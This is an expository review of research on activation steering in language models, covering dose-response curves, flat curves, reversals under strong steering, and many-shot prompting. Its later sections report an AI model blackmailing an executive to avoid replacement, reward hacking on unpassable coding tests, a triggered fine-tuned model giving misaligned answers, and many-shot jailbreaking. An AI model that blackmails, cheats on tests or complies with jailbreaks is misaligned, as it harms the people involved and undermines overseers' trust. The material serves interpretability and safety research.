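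Comparing the two letter formats gives an estimate of how much of the steering effect concerns correctness. If the vector pushes the model partly towards whichever letter means "correct" and partly towards the letter A, the two effects add up when A means correct and oppose each other when B does. Slopes of 1.30 and 0.46 then correspond to 0.88 logits for correctness and 0.42 for the letter. Halfway through the layers, where Jang and colleagues measured slopes of 0.61 and 0.49, the estimates are 0.55 for correctness and 0.06 for the letter. Nine-tenths of the way through, the slope for the B/A format was −0.16, so steering towards "correct" made the model slightly less inclined to give that answer. The estimates for correctness and letter assume that the model turns its judgment into a letter equally well under both formats, which may not be true.

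Other results from the study suggest that judgment and wording mix in the later layers. Jang and colleagues trained a simple predictor to read the judgment from the activations under the ordinary question, then applied it when the question was whether the answer was *incorrect*. Halfway through the layers, it worked equally well on both questions. At the final layer, its chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one fell from 0.815 to 0.650. The score recovered to 0.802 once they removed a few directions that track how the model has to phrase its reply. So a late-layer vector labelled "judgment" can include a preference for particular words.

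### Moral attitudes in 14 models

The broadest evidence for steady curves concerns moral attitudes. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns in psychology's moral foundations theory. Each vector is the difference between a model's average activations on about 200 short scenarios about one concern and on contrasting scenarios, rescaled to a length of 1. The dose, ρ, is the size of the added vector as a fraction of the normal size of the activations at the layer where it is added, with a negative sign when the vector is subtracted. It took seven values from −0.20 to 0.20. The response is the model's score on a moral questionnaire with a five-point scale, calculated from the probabilities it gives to the five options.

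The study covers seven base models, which have learned only to predict text, and their instruction-tuned versions. For each model and concern, Yu and colleagues steered at every layer and fitted a straight line to the seven scores. A layer passed their filter if the line had a positive slope, a p-value of at most 0.05 and an R² of at least 0.90, meaning it explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores. They then kept the passing layer with the steepest slope. Of the 70 combinations of model and concern, 68 had a layer that passed. The exceptions were care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B.

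The figure of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because it means only that a search through all the layers found at least one rising, nearly straight line. The filter would usually discard a layer before the comparison if its curve had a threshold, a peak or a downward slope. Without the filter, the procedure sometimes chose one of the first two layers, where noise produced steep lines that fitted poorly. But because the filter selects for straightness, the straightness of the chosen curves can't count as a finding. Yu and colleagues also used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and measure the slope, so each slope is a best case. Tan and colleagues chose their layer on separate validation questions.

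The filter also lets through curves that bend visibly. For example, a response equal to tanh(10ρ) follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. It reaches 0.46 at a dose of 0.05, 0.76 at 0.10 and 0.96 at 0.20, so the effect per unit of dose is more than four times as large at the start as at the end. A straight line through the seven points still has an R² of 0.94. The p-value adds nothing to the filter, because with seven points any line with an R² of 0.90 has a p-value below 0.002.

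The slopes are modest and vary widely. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42 per unit of ρ, so the strongest push moved the score by about 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The base version had a slope of 0.41. Instruction tuning raised the slope of Mistral-7B from 0.13 to 2.62, but in the Qwen models it cut the slope to between a quarter and a half of its base value. The shallow slope in base Mistral may partly reflect how badly base models follow the format of a questionnaire. It doesn't mean that the model fails to represent moral concerns, since the activations of all seven base models distinguished each of the five concerns from ordinary social norms.

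### What a straight line proves

Near zero, any smooth response can be written as

m(α) ≈ m(0) + m′(0)α + ½m″(0)α²

Here m′(0) is the slope of the curve at dose zero and m″(0) measures how sharply it bends there. Halving the dose halves the second term but quarters the third. So unless the slope is exactly zero, the curve will look straight at small enough doses, for any system and any steering direction. This includes random directions, though their lines are usually shallow.

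Tan and colleagues raise this point about earlier support for the linear representation hypothesis. Most of that support came from inputs similar to those used to build the vector, which tests only whether the model is linear locally. The hypothesis makes a global claim, that one direction stands for the concept everywhere. (They attribute local linearity to all continuous functions, but the function has to be differentiable, since a continuous curve can have a kink at zero.)

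Testing only a short range of doses can make a curved response look linear. Suppose a model stores a concept as an angle around a circle, and the response to steering is the sine of the dose. The curve stays within about 4% of a straight line up to a dose of 0.5, then peaks at about 1.6 and returns to zero at about 3.1. An experimenter who stopped at 0.5 would report a linear effect, even though no single direction represents the concept.

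The range of steering strengths over which behaviour rises in a straight line is therefore more informative than the straightness itself, and that range needs a meaningful unit. Jang and colleagues covered one standard deviation of normal variation on either side. Yu and colleagues stopped at 20% of the normal size of the activations. To check that the models could still do other things, they measured accuracy on the MMLU exam, which fell by at most 2.25 percentage points within that range across the 11 models they tested. At 40% it fell by as much as 5.2 points. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive an S-shaped curve from their theory of steering strength, and one would also expect a straight section in the middle of that curve.

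A dose range that is safe for one kind of test may be far too wide for another. In their moral study, Yu and colleagues steered a single token position and read the next-token probabilities. The blogger bamdad, in *Same recipe, different curves*, also measured the dose as a fraction of the normal activation size, but steered models while they wrote whole texts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the effect of a formality vector peaked at a dose of about 0.05, then reversed as the text became incoherent. That dose is about a quarter of the largest one in the moral study, which included models of the same family and size.

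Specificity is the second thing to look for. The average random slope of almost zero in Jang and colleagues' experiment is encouraging, but steep slopes in opposite directions could produce the same average. Plotting the spread is safer, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* does for sycophancy by showing its random vectors as a band. On Gemma, the average curve for the vectors built from critical roles, such as a sceptic, was outside the band once the coefficient reached 1,000.

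The hardest test of a steering effect is a change of format or prompt. Tan and colleagues built vectors from plain prompts, then applied them to prompts that also told the model to show or avoid the trait. Traits that steered well in the first setting tended to steer well in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. But the effect was weaker on average in the second setting, and it transferred less well when the new prompt alone changed the model's behaviour. This is a problem for research on latent dispositions because the interesting settings are often those where a model behaves differently from usual.

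The moral vectors passed a more demanding version of the test. A vector that made a model agree with everything could raise the model's score on a questionnaire about fairness or loyalty. Yu and colleagues therefore applied their vectors to a different questionnaire, about personal values. Its scoring subtracts each respondent's average answer, which removes a general tendency to agree. They also asked the models to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. Psychologists have found that people who stress loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative, and steering reproduced this pattern. That result would be surprising if the vectors affected only how the models responded to the wording of the first questionnaire. But these are still self-descriptions, which may differ from how the models act.

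### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average slope can be positive while many individual slopes are negative. Tan and colleagues fitted a line to each question and found that the slopes varied widely for every trait. In several datasets, steering towards the trait made the model less likely to choose the matching answer on almost half of the questions. They call these questions anti-steerable. In some datasets, the slopes formed two clusters, one positive and one negative.

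Part of the explanation is that models prefer particular letters, as they did in the judgment experiment. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter marked the trait, which should have cancelled the letters out of the vector. But models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed from trait to trait. It was B for a dataset about corrigibility (accepting correction from humans) and A for one about a model's awareness of being a language model. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 logits per unit towards the trait and 1 logit per unit towards B. The slope will be 1.5 on the questions where B marks the trait and −0.5 on the rest. Strengthening the vector then moves the model away from the trait on half of the questions, even though the average slope is 0.5 and the vector does contain the trait.

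Preferences for one answer letter over another, and for Yes over No, accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and very little in others. Braun looked for a cause in the activations, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 further questions to test it. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. It was more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and also where the positive and negative examples formed separate groups along the vector. Both patterns fit the idea that steering fails when a trait has no single direction in the model.

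Better prompts did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions to show the trait and some with five worked examples of it. Vectors for the same trait could be almost unrelated, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet they performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. So none of them can be the only direction for the trait, even if each produces a rising curve.

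When 50% of inputs move the wrong way, this can mean either that two large groups are moving in opposite directions or that there are hundreds of negligible changes. A vector with no real effect would still nudge each answer slightly up or down, and about half of the nudges would be down. In Braun's six most steerable datasets, the average shift at a strength of 1 was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, depending on the type of training prompt, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable, about half moved the wrong way, and the average shift was negative for some prompt types. The full set of slopes for individual questions would distinguish between the two explanations.

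### Why a curve can be flat

The simplest reason for a flat curve is that the behaviour has no room to increase. In bamdad's experiments, Mistral-7B's text already scored 4.83 on a formality scale from 0 to 5 before any steering, so a positive dose could barely raise the score. A strong disposition can therefore produce a flat curve. Steering in the other direction or measuring logits avoids this problem.

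Negative doses hardly changed Mistral's formality either, although it had plenty of room to fall. To find out why, bamdad rebuilt the formality vector several times from different subsets of the training pairs. The new vectors had cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so the supposedly formal direction sometimes reversed. The fault therefore lay in the formality vector, since the sentiment and verbosity vectors were stable on the same model (0.95 and 0.93) and the sentiment vector steered successfully.

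bamdad concludes that this vector was noise, but the figures suggest something slightly different. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in so large a space are nearly always within a few hundredths of a right angle. A similarity of −0.81 means that two attempts found almost the same line and disagreed about which end was formal. This would happen if the line tracked some other difference between the training texts. In either case, the flat curve reveals nothing about whether Mistral can become less formal.

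From this example, bamdad derives the rule that a flat curve should be attributed to the vector if the vector is unstable, and to the model if it is stable. The first inference is sound, but the second goes too far, because a vector can be stable by consistently capturing the wrong thing, such as the presence of an instruction. When Braun put instructions or worked examples in the training prompts and left out the answers, as few as ten pairs gave vectors nearly identical to those from the full data, yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

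Too little training data can also make a vector unstable, but this is easy to check. For most of Braun's datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 to the one from 500. bamdad had only 69 pairs for formality. On Qwen2.5-7B, vectors rebuilt from 90% of those pairs had a similarity of 0.97 to each other, which fell to 0.64 when they were rebuilt from 70%.

A good steering vector can still give misleading results if it is applied at the wrong layer. In the judgment experiment, the slope for the B/A format was 0.46 three-quarters of the way through the model and −0.16 nine-tenths of the way through. If the slope changed smoothly between those depths, steering somewhere between them would have had no effect on that format. Experimenters can guard against this by sweeping over layers, provided that they then test the chosen layer on new questions.

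A vector may also combine components that work against each other. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the authority vector's slope was only 17% as steep as the care vector's, and the loyalty vector was also weak. Yu and colleagues then steered with sparse features, which are directions that a separate network finds by breaking each activation down into a few active parts. When they combined the ten features most closely aligned with each moral vector, authority and loyalty responded clearly. Across four models, the sparse features had a steeper slope than the original vector in 17 of 20 comparisons.

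This shows that a nearly flat curve can result from the choice of direction even when the model is able to respond. However, the sparse features also disrupted the same model more, lowering its MMLU score by about 3.4 points at the highest dose in each direction, compared with 0.6 points or less for the ordinary vectors. Some of the extra slope may therefore be linked to this broader disruption.

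Finally, a trait may follow a curve through the model's activations rather than a straight line. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tests a method that follows this curvature and finds it most effective where the curvature is greatest. If the curve is strong, a fixed vector points the right way for some inputs and the wrong way for others. The vector's average effect can then be close to zero even though the trait still influences the model's behaviour.

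One way to test for this is to check whether another straight direction separates the examples better, but only a test on new examples can show that such a direction is real. Braun found that standard classifiers could separate positive from negative examples almost completely, even in datasets that steered badly. But each classifier had only 1,000 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and with so few examples a straight cut can separate almost any two groups, including groups chosen at random.

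### Does a flat curve mean that the disposition is absent?

A flat dose-response curve shows only that one vector, at one layer and over one range of doses, failed to change one measure of behaviour. The trait may still be present, and may even be at its maximum. There is also no simple way to predict which traits will respond. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, neither the vector's length nor the layer's depth predicted how the five traits behaved.

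A flat curve may also reflect the test questions more than the model. Tan and colleagues found that largely the same traits steered well in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B (a rank correlation of 0.77), although the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This may be because different models represent the same traits in similar ways, as they suggest, or because a badly written set of questions fails on both models. In the second case, a flat curve is not evidence about either model's dispositions.

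A null result becomes more informative as the experimenter rules out other explanations for it. The vector should be stable and should separate new positive and negative examples. The same recipe should steer the same model on another trait, as bamdad's did for sentiment on Mistral. The individual slopes should cluster around zero, which excludes large opposite effects that cancel out in the average. The result should hold at several layers and in more than one answer format. The doses should extend to the point where random vectors start to disturb the model.

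A flat dose-response curve is best reported as a limit on the size of the effect. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.25% without steering (log-odds of −6), and the experiment rules out any slope above 0.1 logits per unit of dose. At a dose of 2, steering could raise the probability to at most 0.30%. That limit applies only to the intervention tested, and a different stimulus could still bring out the behaviour. The model that Saxena fine-tuned on harmful medical answers gave no misaligned answers until its trigger phrase appeared, and a steering vector built from prompts without the phrase might also miss the tendency.

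## Why does behaviour reverse or break down under strong steering?

Strong steering can undo an effect that weaker steering produced. In Pinto's run on OLMo-2-7B, for example, the response fell from near its maximum to zero. Such a fall has several possible causes, which imply very different things about what the model represents. It can happen even when the model is undamaged, because strengthening a trait favours its most extreme expressions and so makes the milder ones rarer.

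### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive this effect from a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each token in its vocabulary belongs to one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a, and all other contexts with a smaller probability b. For example, if lowercase and capital letters are two concepts, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The model stores one list of numbers per context and uses a matrix, rather than a stack of layers, to turn that list into logits. The derivation assumes perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its data.

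The steering vector is the usual difference between two averages. Because the matrix is linear, steering at strength α adds αM(z) to the logit of each token, apart from a constant that all tokens share. M(z) is the average of log p(z) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all the others. The steered probability of a token is then

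p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where p(z) is the probability without steering and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Three tokens are enough to show the consequences. Suppose a vector for cruelty acts on "fine" (M = 0), "rude" (M = 1) and "cruel" (M = 2), and the last two make up the target concept:

| Steering strength α | "fine" | "rude" | "cruel" | "rude" and "cruel" together |
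|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |

The concept's total probability rises all the way, but "rude" peaks at 32% near a strength of 2.25 and then declines. The reason is in the slope of a single token's curve:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − average M)

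The average weights each token by its current probability, and a token gains probability only while its M is above this average. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so the average rises towards the highest M in the vocabulary. Every token below that maximum therefore starts to lose probability at some strength. In the example, the average starts at 0.11 and passes 1 at a strength of 2.25, which is exactly where the probability of "rude" starts to fall. Tokens outside the target concept have a lower M, so their probabilities start to fall earlier than those of any token inside it.

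The total probability of the concept's tokens, however, can't fall. The slope of its log-odds is the average M of those tokens minus the average M of all the others, and this difference is always positive. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, though not quite the standard one, because the slope of the log-odds changes. In the example, that slope starts at 1.1 and approaches 2 as "cruel" replaces "rude".

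Pinto points out that this stretching of the dose axis depends on the context. After a harsher prompt, with starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, "rude" would peak at a strength of 0.9. Raising the strength past 1.5 would make "rude" more likely after the first prompt and less likely after the second, even with the same vector and model.

An experimenter who scores one narrow expression of a trait can therefore record an overshooting curve while the trait itself is still getting stronger.

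### The cost of steering, and its limit

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the simplified model, the loss (the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next) changes in each context by

change in loss = log Σ p(z)·exp(αM(z)) − α·Σ p(z)M(z) ≈ ½·Var(M)·α²

Var(M) is the variance of M across the tokens that might come next. The added loss has no term proportional to α because perfect training has already brought the loss to its minimum, where a small step in either direction changes it very little. In the three-token example, a strength of 0.1 adds about 0.0006 to the loss and a strength of 0.2 adds about 0.0025, roughly four times as much. But the trait's log-odds grow almost in proportion to small doses, so weak steering can change the trait while appearing to have no side effects. A real model is not perfectly trained, so a small push in some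 directions could even lower its loss.

The simplified model is unreliable at extreme strengths because real transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before each block and again before producing logits. After steering, the final activation is h + αv + R, where R is the later layers' total response to the steering. Because those layers rescale their inputs, R stays bounded as α grows, and αv eventually dominates the sum.

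Suppose that v is (2, −1), R is zero and rescaling sets each activation's length to 1. At a strength of 100, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (0.90, −0.43) and one of (3, 0) becomes (0.90, −0.44), so the two prompts are practically indistinguishable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits converge to those of the rescaled vector alone, so the loss levels off and the answer no longer depends on the question. Behaviour at such a dose is evidence about which tokens the vector promotes, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model tends to act in the situation the prompt describes.

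### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They tracked the probabilities of the tokens that were most likely at a strength of 200. Most of these probabilities peaked and then declined, while a few kept rising. For evil, the tokens that came to dominate included "murderous" and "deadly". Loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths.

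To measure whole concepts, they sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked a judge model whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were roughly S-shaped. But the judge was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so gibberish made of cruel words would count as showing cruelty. That criterion is reasonable for a theory about token probabilities, but a study that also required coherence could have found a downturn in the same outputs.

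The mismatches were most common with steering at early layers, where the curves were erratic and the most probable tokens were often unrelated to the concept. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models, and lying gave less regular curves than joy. At some strengths the most probable token was a dash or a full stop, and the text degenerated. The theory predicts that the tokens with the highest M eventually become the most probable as steering strength increases. This held for steering at the final layer but not generally at intermediate ones, where later layers transform the effect of steering before it reaches the output.

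One apparent reversal came from errors by the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. New instructions with examples of such near misses removed most of this early spike, so the curve no longer appeared to reverse.

### Three patterns in an AI agent

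The theory concerns the next token, whereas an agent's behaviour unfolds over many steps. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one token. In each of 50 scenarios the model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. These are the results for three of the five traits, with the vector added at every token position:

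| Vector and strength | Questions to the user, per scenario | Other tool calls, per scenario | Scenarios with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy, 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy, 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy, 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Deference, 1 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 58% |
| Deference, 2 | 0.38 | 1.22 | 46% |
| Deference, 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
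| Tool use, 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use, 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use, 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

The dose-response curves for autonomy and deference are inverted Us when the response is the number of tool calls other than questions to the user. At the highest doses, the model uses no tools. But the same autonomy runs show no late reversal when the response is the number of questions to the user. The model already asks almost nothing at a strength of 3, so its silence at 5 looks like a further increase in autonomy.

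This flaw affects one of the study's main conclusions. The autonomy score gives full marks to any scenario in which the model doesn't ask the user a question, even if it does nothing. All five vectors raised this score, which the study treats as evidence that they act on one shared tendency to work independently. But the largest increases came from the persistence and risk calibration vectors, which only suppressed questions, so part of the apparent autonomy may be inactivity. The deference vector is also puzzling, because it made the model consult the user less.

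The study describes the tool-use curve as a passage through instability into a new, stable way of behaving. The share of scenarios without tool calls shows the instability, rising from 38% to 58% before falling to 26%. The average number of other tool calls never dips. The study's plot turns down at a strength of 3 because it shows Cohen's d, the change in the average divided by the spread between scenarios. At that strength d is only 0.39, although the average has risen by 3.7 calls. The standard deviation must therefore be roughly 13 calls, so a few scenarios with dozens of calls account for much of the average. Web searches made up 88% of all calls. The new behaviour is real, but these figures are weak evidence that it is a stable mode across scenarios.

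The size of the steering vector did not determine when the model collapsed. At a strength of 3, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times the study's measure of typical activation size, and the model still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios. The deference vector at the same strength was smaller, at 10.2 times that measure, but the model made no tool calls.

### Emotion vectors in small and large models

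In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered an aggressive text towards calm in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and scored the result with a separate emotion classifier. The scores changed abruptly between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, with the probability of anger falling from 0.945 to 0.041 and that of joy rising from 0.001 to 0.527.

These strengths are fractions of the normal activation size, but Jeong added the vector at every layer. GPT-2 has twelve layers, so a strength of 0.02 gives a total addition of about a quarter of the normal size if the additions simply accumulate. Greedy decoding may also have made the jump more abrupt, since a small change in probabilities can change an early word, which can then change the rest of the text.

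Jeong describes three landmarks on the dose axis: a flip point where the behaviour changes, a sweet spot where steering works best, and a collapse point where the text breaks down. Jeong gives a figure only for GPT-2's flip point, and suggests 0.005 as a safe starting strength for all nine models. Jeong also calls the dose-response relationship monotonic, which may be true of the emotion measured in the activations but can't be true of usable text, which collapses at high doses.

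Models break down in different ways under strong steering. Jeong tracked this with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. As the steering strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B's output rose from 15 to 1,870, a sign of incoherence. For Gemma-3-1B it fell from 40 to 25, because the model had begun to repeat single words such as "contentment", which are easy to predict. Perplexity fell even further for Gemma-2-2B, from 30 to 5, yet Jeong classes that model's output as coherent. Low perplexity therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, and someone has to read the text to check.

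The evidence on harmful behaviour in a large model comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about 171 emotions. They averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral text varies. They express steering strength as a fraction of the average activation size, such as 0.5 in a test of which activities the model prefers.

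In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time without steering, and the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Jeong, who did not run this experiment, gives the rates as 72% with the "desperate" vector and zero with the "calm" vector.

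Both vectors also affected reward hacking, which means passing a test by exploiting a loophole. The model was given coding tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. It cheated more when steered toward desperation and less when steered toward calm. Subtracting the calm vector made the model cheat with capitalised outbursts, while adding the desperate vector increased cheating just as much, sometimes in a composed tone. An experimenter who measured only emotional language could have recorded a flat curve while the cheating increased.

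Steering with the "angry" vector is the clearest case of reversal without breakdown. A moderate dose increased blackmail. At a high dose, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage, so the blackmail rate fell even though the behaviour remained harmful and purposeful.

In the three-token example, "cruel" displaces "rude" as steering gets stronger. If the vector favours retaliation in general, exposure may displace blackmail in the same way, because it is the stronger form of retaliation. Strong anger may also impair planning, and blackmail requires the patience to hold a secret back. If so, a strongly steered model would do worse on other tasks that need restraint, including tasks where it has nobody to retaliate against.

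### Telling the causes of a fall apart

The simplest reason for a curve to fall is that the text becomes garbled and no longer expresses anything. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that stronger uniform steering of Qwen3.6-27B raised cross-entropy and lowered a judge's coherence ratings. A fall of this kind is little evidence about the trait. It limits the range of steering strengths at which the experimenter can measure the trait, so the height of the peak depends partly on how much disruption the model can withstand.

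*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses two tests to distinguish garbled text from coherent text that lacks the intended content. First, at least 75% of the steered texts at each dose must pass checks for length, repetition and variety of words. The researchers then feed the texts back through the model without steering and check whether its activations have moved in the intended direction. Text that fails the first test is garbled. If it passes the first but fails the second, the model is still coherent but the vector hasn't produced the intended content, which puts the vector's label in doubt.

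The measured rate can also fall because of the coherence filter, which drops garbled answers before the experimenter computes the rate. Such a fall is not evidence about the representation. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, a moderate dose gives 60 coherent answers with the trait, 30 coherent answers without it and 10 garbled ones. The rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. At a stronger dose the vector affects 80 answers, of which 70 are garbled and 10 are coherent and show the trait. The 20 unaffected answers stay coherent. The rate drops to 10 out of 30, or 33%, although the vector affects more answers than before. The measured rate can fall this way in work on emergent misalignment too, when coherent answers run out.

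Filtering can also hide a reversal. *Playing Devil's Advocate* leaves degraded conditions out of its sycophancy curves, so a curve may end before the behaviour reverses. Plotting the number of coherent answers beside each rate reveals both problems.

When a different coherent behaviour replaces the one being scored, the fall in the score suggests that the vector represents something broader than that behaviour, as with anger and blackmail, or something other than its label. To detect this, the experimenter has to score the behaviours that might replace the original one. An experimenter who measured only the blackmail rate could not tell a model that had calmed down from one that had told everyone about the affair.

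A deeper cause is that strong steering can push activations outside the range seen in training, which can lead to garbled text or a change of behaviour. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that the later layers process an activation less reliably as it moves away from that range. They measure two quantities on pairs of prewritten answers, one with the trait and one without. Preference is the log-odds between the two answers, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of them. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose linearly at small steering strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction.

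Their equation for preference multiplies a straight line by a reliability factor. In its simplest form, with steering strength m and slope s, the preference is

s·m·(1 + m²/L)⁻ᵖ

L sets how far the model can be pushed before reliability drops, and p sets how quickly it drops. If p is ½, the curve levels off. If p is larger, the curve peaks at a strength of √(L/(2p − 1)) and then declines towards zero, so the same mechanism can produce a plateau or a reversal. Loss of reliability alone would therefore erase a preference but not create a growing preference for the opposite.

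The full equation explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But it has up to nine adjustable parameters, and fitting it does not involve measuring how far the activations had moved from their usual range. The close fit is therefore good evidence for the shape of the curve but weak evidence for the explanation. The measure of utility is also narrow, because it drops whenever the model prefers some third answer, even a sensible one.

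*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts form a countable set, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and practically any push misses them all. This is true even of small doses, where the curve still rises, so being outside the natural range can't by itself explain a reversal. The explanation must depend on the distance and direction of the push. If a reversal appears only at doses where random vectors of the same length also disrupt the model, the trait's direction probably has a meaning only within a limited region. Behaviour beyond that region is poor evidence of what a prompt could bring out.

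A reversal may come from a small part of the steering vector. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions of high curvature, along which the effect of steering changes fastest as the vector changes. In every condition they tested, steering along these directions alone moved 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way. Removing them from a steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3% but reduced its curvature by a median factor of four.

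If the effect of a dose α is roughly sα − ½κα², where s is the slope at zero dose and κ is the curvature, it peaks at α = s/κ. Cutting κ to a quarter while s stays the same would move the peak to four times the original dose. If an experimenter repeats the sweep with the trimmed vector and the reversal moves to a much higher dose, the original reversal was due more to an impurity in the vector than to a limit on how far the model can express the trait.

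## How does behaviour change as examples are added to the prompt?

As examples are added to a prompt, behaviour usually changes along an S-shaped curve. The first few examples have little effect, the next few dozen have a large effect, and the rest add little because the behaviour is already near its limit. Steering can produce activations that no prompt could, so curves made with prompts are closer to what a model might do in ordinary use. Prompt curves are still hard to interpret, because a model may follow examples without any prior tendency towards the behaviour, either by learning a new rule from them or by just continuing a pattern.

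### The first many-shot curves

Many-shot prompting places dozens or hundreds of examples of a behaviour in the prompt. It became practical in 2023, when models began to accept much longer texts. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which gives dose-response curves for unwanted behaviour. The curves show how readily a model gave an unwanted answer to a new question as the number of examples, n, increased. On several kinds of harmful request, Claude 2.0 never complied after 5 examples but did so consistently after 256. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested give the unwanted answers.

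These figures suggest a threshold, but the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. The average negative log-probability of the unwanted answer, a kind of loss, followed a power law:

loss = Cn^(−α) + K

C is the amount of loss that examples can remove, α sets how fast they remove it, and K is the loss that would remain after infinitely many examples. If C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is 0, the loss is 4 after one example, 2 after four, 1 after sixteen and 0.5 after sixty-four, which corresponds to probabilities of about 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the loss, and there is no threshold at which the behaviour switches on.

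Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the unwanted behaviour depends on the model's general ability to learn from a prompt. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. Ordinary safety training made the unwanted answers less likely at the start but did not reduce the exponent. In the example above, training that doubled C would quadruple the number of examples needed to reach a given probability, but the model would still reach it with enough examples.

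Agarwal and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), extended the method to hundreds or thousands of examples. In one task, the model classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the researchers had swapped the meanings of the labels. The model had to work out the new meanings from the examples.

Adding examples does not always improve accuracy. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 examples improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8%, and that accuracy fell between 64 and 512. A model trained specifically for prompts with many examples gained more than 15% over the same range and kept improving up to 1,024 examples.

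### Examples as evidence

A power law describes the curve but does not explain it. Xie and colleagues proposed an explanation in which a model learns many possible tasks from its training text and uses the examples to infer which one applies. If that is right, Bayes' rule should predict the curve. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives that prediction.

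Take two tasks, the one that the examples demonstrate and an alternative. Before any examples, the model gives them probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. The demonstrated task makes each example likely to degree P⁺, and the alternative makes it likely to degree P⁻. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the demonstrated task by P⁺/P⁻, so after n examples

log-odds = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + n·log(P⁺/P⁻)

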